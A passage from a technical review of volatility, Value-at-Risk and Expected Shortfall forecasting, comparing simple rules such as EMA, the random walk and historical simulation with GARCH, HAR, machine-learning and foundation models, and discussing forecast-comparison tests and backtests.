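The Giacomini-White test is usually the more relevant one for comparing a model with the random walk or an EMA, because the Clark-West test corrects for estimation error and so removes the simple rules' main advantage. The Clark-West test is more useful for finding out whether a new variable contains any information about future risk. A model with a significant Clark-West result but a higher average loss than its baseline has not beaten that baseline.

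An analyst may not know in advance whether two models are effectively the same. To handle this case, Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, add a small random disturbance to both the numerator and the denominator of the Diebold-Mariano statistic.

### Comparing many models at once

The more models a study tests, the more likely it is that one will beat the baseline by chance. If 20 models are no better than the baseline and their results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to beat it at the 5% significance level. Many published comparisons involve more than 20 combinations of models, settings and forecast horizons.

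In 2005 Peter Hansen published a test of superior predictive ability that accounts for the chance that the best of several candidates beat the baseline by luck. Its null hypothesis is that none of the candidates is better than the baseline. The analyst divides each candidate's average improvement by its standard error and takes the largest result, or zero if no candidate improved on the baseline. To estimate how large this result could be by luck, the analyst resamples the test days at random, in blocks if the losses are correlated over time, and adjusts the losses so that no candidate has a real advantage. The p-value is the share of resamples in which the best result is at least as large as the actual one.

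Each resample keeps all the candidates' losses for a day together, so the test accounts for similarities between models. The test also reduces the influence of clearly bad candidates, which would otherwise make it harder for a good one to pass.

Upadhyay applied the test to forecasts of price changes, with a forecast of no change as the baseline. In each of two markets, none of the 60 combinations of model, input and horizon improved on the baseline, so the largest result was zero and the p-value was 1.000.

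Rejecting the null hypothesis shows that at least one candidate beats the baseline, but it doesn't identify all the good ones. The model confidence set, which Hansen and colleagues introduced in 2011, doesn't need a baseline. The analyst starts with every model and tests whether all are equally accurate. If the test rejects this, the analyst removes the worst model and repeats the test on the rest, until the remaining models are statistically indistinguishable. In large samples, the final set contains the best model with a probability the analyst chooses, such as 90%.

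If the data are noisy, the test may be unable to remove any models, so a place in the set is only weak evidence that a model forecasts well. Brini compared 17 models on 50 assets and found that the set contained several models for most assets. If an EMA and a neural network both stay in the set, the comparison hasn't established either that the network is better or that the two are equally good.

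### Backtests that require a model to beat a standard

Banks also have to show regulators that their VaR and ES forecasts are acceptable. They do this with a backtest, which compares the forecasts with actual returns. The traditional backtest checks whether a single model is correct. Under the international banking rules, a 1% VaR model is graded by how many times the loss exceeds the forecast over 250 days. A correct model would average 2.5 of these breaches. Up to four breaches put the model in the green zone, and more put it in the yellow or red zone.

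A poor model can pass this test. A VaR forecast that never changes can have the right number of breaches over many years even if almost all of them occur in crises. Nolde and Ziegel (2016), in *Elicitability and backtesting*, simulated 5,000 days of returns and found that some models that assumed the wrong return distribution had almost exactly the right share of breaches at the 1% level. More demanding traditional tests also check whether earlier information predicts the breaches, but they don't rank models against each other.

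A comparative backtest replaces the question "is this model correct?" with "is it better than a standard one?" The analyst calculates the Diebold-Mariano statistic from pinball losses for VaR, or from joint losses for VaR and ES. With a 5% significance level, the zones are:

| Zone | Diebold-Mariano statistic | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below −1.645 | The bank's model is significantly better than the standard |
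| Yellow | Between −1.645 and 1.645 | The data don't settle which is better |
| Red | Above 1.645 | The bank's model is significantly worse than the standard |

Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, emphasise that a comparative backtest can reverse the burden of proof. In a traditional backtest, the regulator has to show that the bank's model is wrong. In a comparative backtest where only the green zone counts as a pass, the bank has to show that its model is better than the benchmark. They compare this to drug approval, where a trial is most convincing if the new drug does better than the existing treatment.

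A simulation tested the idea on returns whose mean changes unpredictably each day. An informed model uses each day's mean, given in advance, while a simple model uses only the long-run distribution of returns. When the bank used the informed model and the simple one was the standard, the traditional VaR test gave a green result in 89% of 10,000 simulations and the comparative test in 88%. For ES, the figures were 94% and 87%.

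The tests gave different results when the bank used the simple model and the informed one was the standard. The simple model still had a 1% chance of a breach every day, so it would pass the traditional VaR test just as often. In the comparative test, swapping the models only reverses the sign of the statistic, so the simple model would be in the red zone about 88% of the time.

The simulation gives the informed model an unusually large advantage by supplying it with half of the variance of returns in advance. A bank's model is unlikely to have an advantage that large over a well-chosen EMA. With only 250 days and two or three expected breaches, most realistic comparisons would probably end in the yellow zone.

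The choice of standard matters here, as it does for a skill score. A bank could easily reach the green zone against a constant VaR forecast, because such a forecast ignores volatility clustering. An EMA would be a more demanding standard, and a regulator could calculate it without estimating anything if the decay factor and the return distribution were fixed in advance.

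## How the simple rules have fared in volatility forecasting

Researchers have compared volatility forecasts since at least the late 1980s. The EMA has often done well in these comparisons, especially when the only data were daily returns. The random-walk rule has usually done worse, because a few daily returns give a noisy estimate of risk. Once realised variance became available, HAR replaced both rules as the usual baseline, and a 2026 comparison of 17 models includes neither rule.

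### Contests based on daily returns

In 1990 Elroy Dimson and Paul Marsh compared five kinds of forecast on UK share data: the random-walk rule, a long-term mean, a moving average, an EMA and regressions. They recommended the EMA and the regressions. Their paper became a well-known argument for simple methods, but it is not evidence against GARCH models, because they didn't test any.

Brooks and Persand review several studies that did include GARCH, and the results conflict. Akgiray found in 1989 that GARCH forecast the monthly volatility of US shares better than an EMA did. West and Cho found in 1995 that GARCH forecast exchange-rate volatility best one week ahead, but no better than other models at longer horizons. Brailsford and Faff found in 1996 that GARCH models were slightly better than simpler ones for monthly Australian share volatility. But the EMA did better in studies of Japan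 and Singapore by Tse in 1991 and by Tse and Tung in 1992.

Each of these studies covered a single country or market. Balaban, Bayar and Faff, in *Forecasting Stock Market Volatility*, ran eleven models on the share indices of fourteen countries. They used daily returns from December 1987 to December 1997, reserved the first 261 weeks for estimation, and forecast the standard deviation of daily returns within each of the next 261 weeks. They applied the simple rules directly to the weekly standard deviations and fitted four GARCH-family models to the daily returns.

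The EMA had the lowest mean absolute error in 12 of the 14 countries and the lowest root mean squared error in 11. On average, its mean absolute error was 21% lower than the random-walk rule's and 6% lower than an AR(1) regression's. The best decay factor was between 0.80 and 0.91 in all but two countries, which gives a half-life of roughly three to seven weeks. A 12-week moving average with declining weights came within about 2% of the EMA, so most of the gain over the random-walk rule came from averaging several weeks rather than from the exact weights.

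The GARCH-type models took the last four places in every country, by margins that are hard to believe. In the UK, actual weekly volatility averaged 0.55% and GARCH's mean absolute error was 0.92%. A forecast of zero volatility every week would have had an error of only 0.55%, and it would have beaten GARCH in all fourteen countries.

The most likely explanation is a mismatch of units. Volatility over a five-day week is √5, or 2.24, times daily volatility. The GARCH errors are about as large as they would be if Balaban and colleagues had compared forecasts for the whole week with outcomes measured per day. If so, the weekly results are not evidence against GARCH. The ranking of the simple methods isn't affected, because they all use the same weekly figures. GARCH-type models also did worse than the simple methods in the monthly forecasts, but by much less.

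The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Value at Risk* (1999) gives better evidence for the EMA. A bank needs to forecast how much each of its assets moves and how they move together, so the study forecast 45 variances and covariances for exchange rates and 36 for interest rates. It compared a plain average, an EMA with a fixed decay factor, an EMA with one that could change, and two GARCH models for several assets at once. The forecasts were for the next day and for the average of the next 63 trading days, and they used 125 to 1,250 days of past data.

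For interest rates, the fixed EMA was best on all but two of the error measures at both horizons. For exchange rates, no method was consistently best. The EMA did well at forecasting the next day, while the plain average did relatively well at forecasting the quarter. The fixed EMA generally beat the more flexible one, which supports the RiskMetrics practice of setting the decay factor in advance.

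GARCH did worst at the longer horizon, where it should in theory have the greatest advantage. With 1,250 days of data, the GARCH models' root mean squared error was 39% to 52% higher for the last day of the quarter than for the next day, while the fixed EMA's was about 6% higher. One GARCH model's error rose by more than 2,700% between the two horizons with 125 days of data, but fell slightly with 500 days. These erratic results suggest that the coefficients were very poorly estimated.

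But the EMA came last on another measure, the likelihood of the actual returns under a normal distribution. This is a serious qualification, because for a single asset that measure ranks forecasts in the same order as QLIKE. *Value at Risk* attributes the result to the fixed decay factor. The EMA's short memory may also have contributed, because it leaves few effective observations for estimating 45 variances and covariances. Some combinations of currencies can then look almost riskless when they aren't.

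By 2005, at least 93 published studies had compared volatility forecasts for shares, share indices, exchange rates and interest rates. Across these studies, no method that uses only past prices was clearly best. A possible ranking puts simple historical methods first, GARCH second and stochastic volatility models, in which volatility has its own random shocks, third.

### Why the verdicts differ

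Some of the disagreement comes from the loss functions. Balaban and colleagues also scored their forecasts with a measure meant to penalise low forecasts. It leaves the errors of high forecasts unchanged and takes the square root of the errors of low ones, which makes small decimals larger. By this measure, a GARCH-type model ranked first in all fourteen countries, and the random-walk rule came last in twelve.

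This reversal is almost no evidence of forecasting skill. The EMA's typical error in the UK was 0.0017. When the forecast was too low, the measure counted an error of that size as 0.041, more than four times GARCH's average error of 0.0092. The GARCH forecasts scored better because they were usually far too high. QLIKE also penalises low forecasts more heavily than high ones, but without this distortion.

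The outcome measure can also favour one kind of model. A standard deviation calculated from five normal returns averages 0.94 times the true volatility. An EMA of such figures has the same downward bias as the outcome, so comparing the two does not reveal it. A perfect GARCH forecast would appear 6% too high.

Dettling and Bühlmann encountered a related problem when they compared forecasts based on five-minute returns with GARCH forecasts based on daily returns. They first used realised volatility as the outcome, which may favour a model trained to predict it. They then tested the forecasts against daily squared returns, which are noisier but don't favour either model. The intraday data still helped, but far less than in the first comparison.

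A single study can favor different methods depending on how the forecasts are used. In 1997 Alexander and Leigh found that the EMA predicted volatility and correlations better than GARCH by statistical measures. In their VaR backtest, however, GARCH had fewer breaches than the EMA, and a plain average had fewer still. The method with the fewest breaches doesn't necessarily have the right number, but a bank that wants to avoid breaches might reasonably prefer the plain average.

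### HAR becomes the usual baseline

When the random-walk rule is applied to realised variance, its accuracy depends on ρ, the correlation between the latest daily value and the one being forecast. The rule's mean squared error is 2(1 − ρ) times the variance of the series. Always forecasting the long-run mean has an error equal to that variance, and a regression on the latest value has an error of 1 − ρ² times it. The random-walk rule therefore beats the long-run mean only if ρ is above one half.

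Brini reports these correlations for 40 large US shares from 2015 to January 2026, and for five currency pairs and five futures contracts from 2009. The table applies the formulas to some of them.

| Daily realised variance | Random-walk rule, next day | Regression, next day | Random-walk rule, 22 days ahead | Regression, 22 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US shares (average correlation) | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.80 | 0.99 |
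| S&P 500 futures | 0.44 | 0.39 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| Euro/dollar | 0.86 | 0.68 | 1.47 | 0.93 |
| Dollar/Canadian dollar | 0.69 | 0.57 | 1.26 | 0.86 |
| Dollar/yen | 1.35 | 0.89 | 1.87 | 1.00 |
| Crude oil futures | 1.61 | 0.96 | 1.91 | 1.00 |

The random-walk rule is clearly useful for forecasting the next day's volatility in S&P 500 futures, but it does worse than the long-run mean for yen and oil. At 22 trading days, or about a month, it does worse than the mean for every currency pair and futures contract in the data, and for the average share. This is because an isolated spike causes two errors, first when the rule fails to predict it and again when the rule predicts another one.

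These figures make the rule look somewhat worse than it is. A few extreme days dominate the squared errors in variance, and the competing forecasts use a mean and a regression slope calculated from the whole sample, which no forecaster would have had at the time. A loss based on ratios, or a forecast of log volatility, would reduce the influence of the extreme days, but neither would remove the rule's basic weakness at a one-month horizon.

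Fulvio Corsi published HAR in 2009. Its weekly and monthly averages reduce the effect of a single day. The model forecasts about as accurately as formal long-memory models and needs only a linear regression, so it became the standard baseline for realised variance. HAR beat the RiskMetrics EMA in Proietti's test, but that EMA gave the newest value too little weight for such precise data.

HAR's lead over a well-tuned EMA is probably much smaller, at least for the next day. Brini's comparison includes a close relative of the EMA, the multiplicative error model (MEM). It forecasts the next day's volatility as a constant plus one multiple of the latest volatility and another multiple of the previous forecast. If the constant is zero and the two multipliers add up to one, the MEM is an EMA. The MEM's average QLIKE is higher than that of Log-HAR, a HAR model fitted to the logarithm of volatility,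 by 1.6% at one day, 4.3% at five days and 13.4% at 22 days.

An EMA fitted to the same data would probably be about as accurate as the MEM one day ahead. It might do worse at 22 days, because its forecasts do not return to a normal level. But an EMA would avoid the error in estimating the MEM's constant, and neither figure comes from a direct test.

How an analyst fits HAR can matter more than the choice between HAR and these other models. When Brini fits it to volatility, its one-day QLIKE is almost identical to Log-HAR's. When he fits the same three averages to variance, the loss is 18.7% higher. Squaring volatility gives the most extreme days much more influence on the coefficients. If an EMA beat a HAR model fitted to variance, that would therefore be weak evidence that the EMA was better than HAR in general.

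### HAR rebuilt from moving averages

HAR's forecast, unlike the EMA's, can change sharply without any news, because the weight on a day drops suddenly when that day leaves the weekly or monthly average. Take the earlier HAR coefficients of 0.4 on the latest day, 0.3 on the weekly average and 0.2 on the monthly average, with an intercept of 0.1. Suppose the daily variance is always 1 except for a single day at 9. On the last day that the spike is in the weekly average, the forecast is 1.55. The next day it falls to 1.07.

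*Risk Everywhere* (Bollerslev, Hood and colleagues, 2018) replaced HAR's averages with several EMAs of realised variance with different memories. The weights on past days decline smoothly, and a regression sets each EMA's contribution. RM2006 used a similar idea, but fixed its weights in advance and used daily returns.

They tested this model on 58 assets: 20 commodities, 21 share indices, 8 bond and interest-rate futures and 9 currencies. The data ran to September 2014 and began as early as 1992 for some assets. The average level of risk varied widely between assets, but after they divided each series by its average, the distributions and autocorrelations were very similar.

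This similarity allowed them to estimate one set of coefficients for many assets at once. Separate coefficients for each asset necessarily fitted the past better, but forecasts on new data were generally more accurate when all assets of the same class shared coefficients, and average accuracy rose again when all 58 assets shared them. The mixture of EMAs had the best average out-of-sample R², both with and without an added measure of global risk.

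The best forecast in this comparison combined several EMAs with different decay factors rather than relying on a single EMA. The results still support the RiskMetrics decision to use the same decay factor for every asset. Pooling reduces estimation error, and here that benefit outweighed the harm from ignoring differences between markets.

### Machine learning against HAR

Machine-learning models can find patterns that a linear regression misses, such as a response to high volatility that depends on how long volatility has been high. Researchers still disagree about whether these models improve volatility forecasts. In 2023 Christensen and colleagues found that machine-learning models beat HAR and its extensions, with the largest gains at longer horizons. They attributed the gains to the models' more persistent forecasts, which came closer to the long memory of realised variance. In 2024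 Branco and colleagues corrected for the number of models tested and concluded that simple linear models were hard to beat.

In the first study, the gains at the one-day horizon were modest when the models had the same inputs as HAR. According to Brini, neural networks had a mean squared error about 5% lower than HAR's, while gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, did worse than HAR.

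Brini also trained three machine-learning models on the past volatility of each asset, and none matched Log-HAR. At one day, the average QLIKE was 17% higher for boosted trees, 14% higher for an ordinary neural network and 5% higher for an LSTM, a network designed for sequences. At five and 22 days, all three were roughly 20% to 37% worse. Part of the gap at these longer horizons arose because Brini had them predict the distant day directly, instead of moving forward one day at a time as Log-HAR did.

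It is unclear why the two studies conflict. Christensen and colleagues trained their networks on 2,964 days and used another 424 to choose settings, while Brini used 1,000 days in total. This difference doesn't seem to explain the conflict, because when Christensen and colleagues cut their training sample to 1,000 days, their networks still had squared errors between 5% below and 1% above those of Log-HAR. Longer training didn't close the gap for Brini's LSTM either. The studies also used different assets, years and training targets (variance in one and log volatility in the other).

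### Foundation models

A network trained on one share has only a few thousand days of data, whereas a foundation model has already been trained on many other series, such as weather, energy use and retail sales. Brini gave nine foundation models the recent volatility of each of the 50 assets, without further training, and compared them with eight econometric models.

The table gives the average ratio of each model's QLIKE to that of Log-HAR, weighting all assets equally. A ratio below one means the model beat Log-HAR. The table includes six of the nine foundation models, with HAR and the MEM for comparison.

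| Model | One day | Five days | 22 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Time Mixers (TTM) | 0.984 | 0.989 | 0.988 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.997 | 1.060 | 1.149 |
| Sundial | 0.999 | 1.087 | 1.183 |
| HAR | 0.999 | 1.008 | 1.068 |
| MEM | 1.016 | 1.043 | 1.134 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 1.039 | 1.113 | 1.260 |
| Toto | 1.169 | 1.241 | 1.132 |
| Lag-Llama | 1.535 | 1.588 | 1.024 |

Of the nine foundation models, only TTM beat Log-HAR at all three horizons, and by at most 1.6%. TTM is also the smallest, with fewer than a million parameters. Most of the others have more than ten million, and the largest has about 200 million. The best foundation model beat the worst by far more than it beat Log-HAR.

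Even TTM's small lead at one and five days may come mostly from forecasting a higher level of variance, rather than from following volatility more closely. All the models forecast too little variance on average, so a somewhat higher forecast can by itself improve a model's QLIKE score. When Brini rescaled every forecast using its own past ratio of realised to forecast variance, TTM lost its lead at one and five days but kept it at 22 days.

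When Brini used log volatility as the input, Sundial's one-day ratio fell to 0.975 and it beat Log-HAR on 47 of the 50 assets, but at five and 22 days no foundation model with log inputs beat Log-HAR on average. Averaging the forecasts of TTM and Log-HAR was about as accurate as using the better of the two, because their errors differed.

Foundation models could have an unfair advantage if their training data included the test period. Brini checked this by comparing each model's accuracy before and after the date of its weight file, the latest its training could have ended. He found no significant change in any of the 27 tests, one for each model and horizon. The check isn't conclusive, since only 83 trading days followed that date for TimesFM 2.5.

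None of the 17 models is an EMA or the random-walk rule. Brini's study is therefore good evidence about foundation models and HAR, but it doesn't show that any foundation model beats the simple rules. This omission matters because HAR doesn't always beat them.

The exception is Upadhyay's test of five-minute volatility, in which Moirai 2.0 beat HAR on Nasdaq-100 futures but lost to the EMA already contained in its input. The same happened on S&P 500 futures, where the QLIKE ratio to HAR was 0.981 for Moirai and 0.968 for the EMA. The EMA gave the newest value a weight of 0.05, which implies a half-life of about 13.5 minutes. Preregistration prevented a search for favourable results, but HAR was still too weak a baseline.

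The result applies to a very short horizon. At 30 minutes and longer, no model beat HAR, and the best alternative had a QLIKE 8% to 12% higher than HAR's. In a later sample of 39 trading days from September and October 2026, no model beat HAR at any horizon.

Upadhyay also cites a much larger 2026 study of 5,000 Chinese stocks by Zhong and colleagues, which found that foundation models didn't beat simple volatility benchmarks, even after fine-tuning (additional training for the task). In Brini's tests, fine-tuning TTM and Sundial on the volatility of US shares up to 2021 didn't consistently improve either model's forecasts for 2022 to 2026.

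### Information that the simple rules ignore

The simple rules have been beaten most clearly by forecasts that use information other than the past values of one risk series, such as the sign of the return. In 2005 Peter Hansen and Asger Lunde tested whether any of 330 models of the GARCH family could beat GARCH(1,1). None did so convincingly for an exchange rate, but for IBM shares, models that let volatility respond more to falls than to rises were clearly better. They were not testing the EMA, but it also ignores the sign of the return and should have the same weakness.

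Brini included a HAR model that splits realised variance into the part from price falls and the part from price rises. It was slightly less accurate at every horizon than a HAR model fitted in the same way without the split, possibly because each part is noisier than the total and the regression has to estimate an extra coefficient. Intraday data therefore don't automatically make the sign of price changes more useful.

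Data from other markets can also help forecast a market's volatility. Bollerslev and colleagues found that volatility spills over between assets and regions, so they added a global risk measure to their mixture of EMAs. A sudden rise in risk abroad may be useful for forecasting a market that hasn't yet reacted, but an EMA of that market's own past can't include it.

Option prices contain even more information. An option is worth more when the underlying price is likely to move a lot, so its market price reflects how much volatility traders expect. The option's implied volatility is the volatility at which a standard pricing formula matches the market price. It can rise before an election or a company's results, when past returns may still be calm. Across the 93 studies published by 2005, implied volatility forecast better than models based on past returns.

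However, implied volatility can't always replace a simple rule, because many assets have no actively traded options. Option buyers also tend to pay extra for protection, so implied volatility is usually higher than the volatility that follows. Unadjusted implied volatility has had mixed results against the random-walk forecast, which is the latest realised volatility. Removing the usual premium improves the option-based forecast in most markets. Brooks and Persand also note that forecasts from past returns contain some information that implied volatility lacks, so combining the two may work better than using either alone.

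### What better forecasts are worth to an investor

A 2% reduction in QLIKE has no obvious monetary value, so Bollerslev and colleagues estimate what forecast accuracy is worth to an imagined investor who divides wealth between one asset and cash and wants to keep risk constant. When forecast volatility doubles, the investor halves the holding of the asset. They assume that the asset's expected return above what cash earns is always proportional to its volatility, so better volatility forecasts help only by keeping risk close to the target.

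Brini uses the same approach with a target volatility of 20% a year. A perfect forecast is then worth 4% of wealth a year to the investor, before trading costs. If x is the realised variance divided by the forecast variance, the annual cost of a wrong forecast is

cost = 4% × (1 − √x)²

If the realised variance is 10% above the forecast, the error costs about one basis point (0.01%) of wealth a year. The cost is 69 basis points if the realised variance is twice the forecast, and 34 if it is half. Because small errors cost so little, replacing a reasonable forecast with a slightly better one has limited value.

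Bollerslev and colleagues estimate that their mixture of EMAs, with the global risk measure, is worth 48 basis points a year more than the best constant forecast, or $4,800 on a $1 million portfolio. The mixture is worth 19 basis points more than a simple model based on daily data, but only 8 more than a plain average of realised volatility over the past 21 days. The plain average therefore delivers 40 of the 48 basis points, so most of the benefit comes from recognising that risk changes and measuring it well rather than from the better model.

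The gains from foundation models are smaller. Before costs, TTM is worth 2.1 basis points a year more than Log-HAR when forecasting one day ahead, or $210 a year on $1 million. At 22 days ahead, its gain is 0.5 basis points and is not statistically significant. Even a perfect forecast of the next day's variance would be worth only about 46 basis points more than Log-HAR.

Trading costs change the ranking, because every revision of the forecast makes the investor buy or sell. At the one-day horizon, the investor trades about 29 times their wealth each year with Log-HAR and 24 times with TTM. After full trading costs, TTM's advantage over Log-HAR rises to 21 basis points, mostly because its forecasts are steadier. The MEM, a close relative of the EMA, is slightly worse than Log-HAR before costs but 17 basis points better after them. An EMA with a long memory might also benefit, since its forecasts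 change slowly, but Brini didn't test one.

The perfect forecast is among the worst choices after trading costs. It follows every daily change in variance, so the investor trades about 73 times the value of the portfolio each year. Trading costs reduce the forecast's value to the investor from 4% of wealth to 1.6%, about one percentage point below that of Log-HAR.

An investor can reduce these costs without changing the forecast by moving only 15% of the way towards the new target position each day. This rule is an EMA of the target positions, with a weight of 0.15 on the newest value. It raises the value of Log-HAR after costs from 2.57% to 3.21% of wealth a year. This gain of 64 basis points is about 30 times what TTM's greater accuracy adds before costs. With gradual trading, even a perfect forecast of the next day's variance is worth only 0.3 basis points a year more than Log-HAR.

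## How the simple rules forecast Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall

VaR and ES forecasts need an estimate of the tails as well as a volatility forecast. RiskMetrics takes the tails from the normal distribution, while banks more often use historical simulation, which relies on past returns instead. Both methods are common baselines, and both have faults. The usual test counts the days when losses exceed VaR, and it often fails to detect these faults.

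### An EMA with normal tails

The RiskMetrics method multiplies the EMA's volatility forecast by a fixed number from the normal distribution. The multiplier is −1.645 for 5% VaR, −2.326 for 1% VaR and −2.338 for 2.5% ES, the measure that the Basel III banking rules emphasise. In the earlier example, the EMA's volatility forecast after the 3% fall was 1.22%, so the 1% VaR and the 2.5% ES are both −2.8%.

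This method assumes that returns are normal once volatility is known, and that the EMA measures volatility exactly. The second assumption causes errors even when the first is true. Suppose returns are normal and volatility never changes. An EMA with a decay factor of 0.94 still fluctuates, and its low forecasts add more breaches than its high forecasts prevent, so the return falls below the 1% VaR on about 1.3% of days.

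The random-walk rule does far worse with squared daily returns, because a quiet day produces a VaR close to zero. Under the same assumptions, the return would breach the 1% VaR on 13% of days. With realised variance from 78 ideal intraday returns, the figure falls to 1.1%, slightly better than the EMA's.

### Historical simulation

Historical simulation calculates VaR and ES directly from past returns, as in the earlier example of the 100-day portfolio, without forecasting volatility. The window of returns is often 250 or 500 days.

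A bank usually applies the method to its current holdings rather than to its past profits. It calculates what those holdings would have gained or lost on each day in the window, given that day's market moves. The bank doesn't have to choose a distribution or model the correlations between thousands of prices, which helps explain the method's popularity.

The method assumes that tomorrow's return is equally likely to resemble any day in the window. Volatility clustering makes this false. Suppose returns are normal and volatility jumps from 1% to 2%. The table shows the chance that the next return breaches the 1% VaR, ignoring random error in the estimates.

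| Trading days since volatility doubled | Historical simulation, 250 days | EMA, decay factor 0.94 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| 10 | 10.5% | 3.6% |
| 50 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| 250 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Historical simulation is equally slow to recover. If volatility falls back by half after a year, the VaR forecast is still about 43% too large 200 trading days later. The forecast then drops as the last turbulent days leave the window, even if nothing has happened in the market.

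A shorter window reacts faster but contains fewer extreme returns. In a 250-day window, the worst 1% is only two and a half returns. Even with constant volatility, the typical error in the 1% VaR is roughly 10% if returns are normal and 17% if they follow a heavy-tailed Student t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom.

### Weighting and rescaling past returns

Age-weighted historical simulation gives recent returns more weight, as an EMA does. In 1998 Boudoukh, Richardson and Whitelaw published a version that sorts the returns from worst to best and adds up their weights until the total reaches 5% or 1%. The return at that point is the VaR.

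Age-weighted historical simulation needs a much longer memory than an EMA of variance. With a decay factor of 0.94, the latest return has a weight of 6%, so a record loss sets the 1% VaR by itself for 29 days. A decay factor of 0.99 makes the forecast steadier but slower to respond. Neither plain nor age-weighted historical simulation raises its risk forecast after an unusually large gain, which can signal higher risk, because the gain doesn't make the lower tail worse.

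Filtered historical simulation corrects this by rescaling past returns to current volatility. It has three steps:

1. Divide each past return by the volatility forecast for that day.
2. Find the 5% or 1% quantile of these scaled returns.
3. Multiply it by tomorrow's volatility forecast.

Suppose an analyst forecasts volatility with an EMA and has 500 scaled returns, of which the fifth worst is −2.7. With a forecast volatility of 1.22%, the 1% VaR is −3.3%, compared with −2.8% from the normal multiplier. The scaled returns also reflect the EMA's past errors, so the quantile partly corrects for the extra breaches those errors cause.

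The method assumes only that the shape of the scaled distribution stays the same. This is more plausible than assuming constant volatility, but the method needs a long history to estimate the tail, and a poor volatility forecast still produces a poor VaR.

### Smoothing the quantile directly

A forecaster can also update VaR without calculating volatility. The simplest rule for a 5% VaR raises the forecast slightly after each day without a breach and lowers it much more after a breach. If the VaR is −2.00%, for example, it might move to −1.99% after a day without a breach and to −2.19% after a breach. Nineteen days without a breach then offset one breach, so the forecast stays level on average when returns breach it 5% of the time.

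This rule makes no assumption about the distribution of returns, but it uses only whether each loss exceeded the VaR, so a loss just beyond the VaR has the same effect as a crash. At the 1% level, it takes 99 days without a breach to offset one breach, so the forecast must either adapt slowly or move erratically.

The CAViaR models that Engle and Manganelli published in 2004 use more information. One common version is

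Vₜ₊₁ = c + b Vₜ + a |rₜ|

where V is VaR written as a positive loss. If c is zero, V is an EMA of absolute returns multiplied by a constant. The analyst fits the coefficients by pinball loss, so they depend heavily on the few returns near or beyond the VaR. Another option is to apply an EMA to daily VaR estimates from intraday prices, which already contain information about each day's tail.

### Why RiskMetrics looked so accurate

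Early tests by J.P. Morgan and other market participants supported RiskMetrics, even though returns have heavier tails than the normal distribution. Pafka and Kondor (2001), in *Evaluating the RiskMetrics Methodology in Measuring Volatility and Value-at-Risk in Financial Markets*, argue that the method looked good because those tests used the 5% VaR and forecast risk only one day ahead.

The one-day horizon helps because tomorrow's variance is usually close to today's, and Nelson showed that even a misspecified model can track current variance closely. Pafka and Kondor expect accuracy to decline when a bank scales the forecast to several days by the square root of time, but they don't measure how quickly it declines.

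The 5% level helps because it lies near the point where the normal distribution and typical heavy-tailed distributions with the same variance have the same quantile. A heavy-tailed distribution has more very large returns and more small ones than a normal distribution with the same variance, so it has fewer of moderate size.

A Student t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom shows the effect clearly. Its variance is 5/3, so multiplying its quantiles by √(3/5), or 0.775, gives the quantiles for a variance of one. The unscaled 1% quantile is −3.365, for example, which becomes −2.61. The expected shortfall at probability θ is

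ES = −0.775 × (5 + q²)/4 × f(q)/θ

where q is the unscaled quantile and f(q) is the unscaled density there. At 2.5%, q is −2.571 and f(q) is 0.0303, which gives an ES of −2.73.

| Measure | Normal | Student t, variance of one | Breach rate if the forecaster uses the normal VaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% VaR | −1.28 | −1.14 | 7.9% |
| 5% VaR | −1.64 | −1.56 | 4.4% |
| 2.5% VaR | −1.96 | −1.99 | 2.6% |
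| 1% VaR | −2.33 | −2.61 | 1.5% |
| 2.5% ES | −2.34 | −2.73 | |
| 1% ES | −2.67 | −3.45 | |

The normal VaR is slightly too large at 5% and almost right at 2.5%, but at 1% the true VaR is 12% larger than the normal figure. ES averages over the whole tail, so the normal ES is less accurate. At 2.5%, the true ES is 17% larger.

Pafka and Kondor use 7 degrees of freedom, which gives less extreme tails, and reach the same conclusion. They also test RiskMetrics on the 30 shares in the Dow Jones Industrial Average from August 1996 to August 2000. Losses exceeded the 5% VaR on 4.7 ± 0.6% of days and the 1% VaR on 1.4 ± 0.3% of days.

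Their explanation fits these numbers well, but heavy tails may not be the only cause of the extra breaches at 1%. The EMA's random error alone would raise that rate to about 1.3%, adding to the effect of heavy tails. At the 5% level, the same error would raise the rate to about 5.5%, but heavy tails would lower it, so the two effects partly cancel.

The problem can be much larger in other markets. In a heavy-tailed distribution that closely fits the Budapest share index, the 5% VaR is 1.76 times the volatility and the 1% VaR is 3.75 times. A bank using the normal distribution's multiplier of 2.33 would need to increase its 1% VaR by about 60%.

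Forecasters can keep the EMA as a volatility forecast and take the multiplier from a Student t distribution or filtered historical simulation instead of a normal distribution. A model that beats only the EMA with normal tails may therefore have a better multiplier rather than a better way to follow changes in risk.

### What a breach count can miss

A correct 1% VaR model averages 2.5 breaches in 250 days, but chance can easily move the count by two or three, so the count is weak evidence of whether a model is right.

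The table gives a model's chance of having at most four breaches, which puts it in the Basel green zone, and its chance of having between one and six, which passes a likelihood-ratio test at the 5% significance level. The calculation treats breaches as independent.

| True breach rate | Chance of the green zone | Chance of passing the likelihood-ratio test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct) | 89% | 91% |
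| 1.5% | 68% | 89% |
| 2% | 44% | 76% |
| 3% | 13% | 37% |

In the Student t example, losses exceed the normal VaR on 1.5% of days. With one year of data, this model would fall in the green zone about two times out of three, and the likelihood-ratio test would fail to reject it 89% of the time. Even with 1,000 days of data, the test would fail to reject it about 66% of the time. Lopez (1999) warned in *Regulatory Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models* that the tests then available to regulators could often accept inaccurate models because of this low power.

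Comparing forecasts by pinball loss avoids some faults of counting breaches, but data are still scarce. Suppose two forecasters know the true volatility, but one uses the Student t multiplier and the other uses the normal one. At the 1% level, the normal forecast's expected pinball loss is only 1.9% higher. The expected Diebold-Mariano statistic would take about 8,200 trading days, or more than 30 years, to reach 1.96.

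*Model Risk of Risk Models* points out that different models can produce vastly different risk forecasts, yet it may be impossible to identify the best one. Large faults, such as a slow response to a crisis, are easier to detect when testing covers the timing of breaches as well as their number.

### Banks' forecasts against simple time-series models

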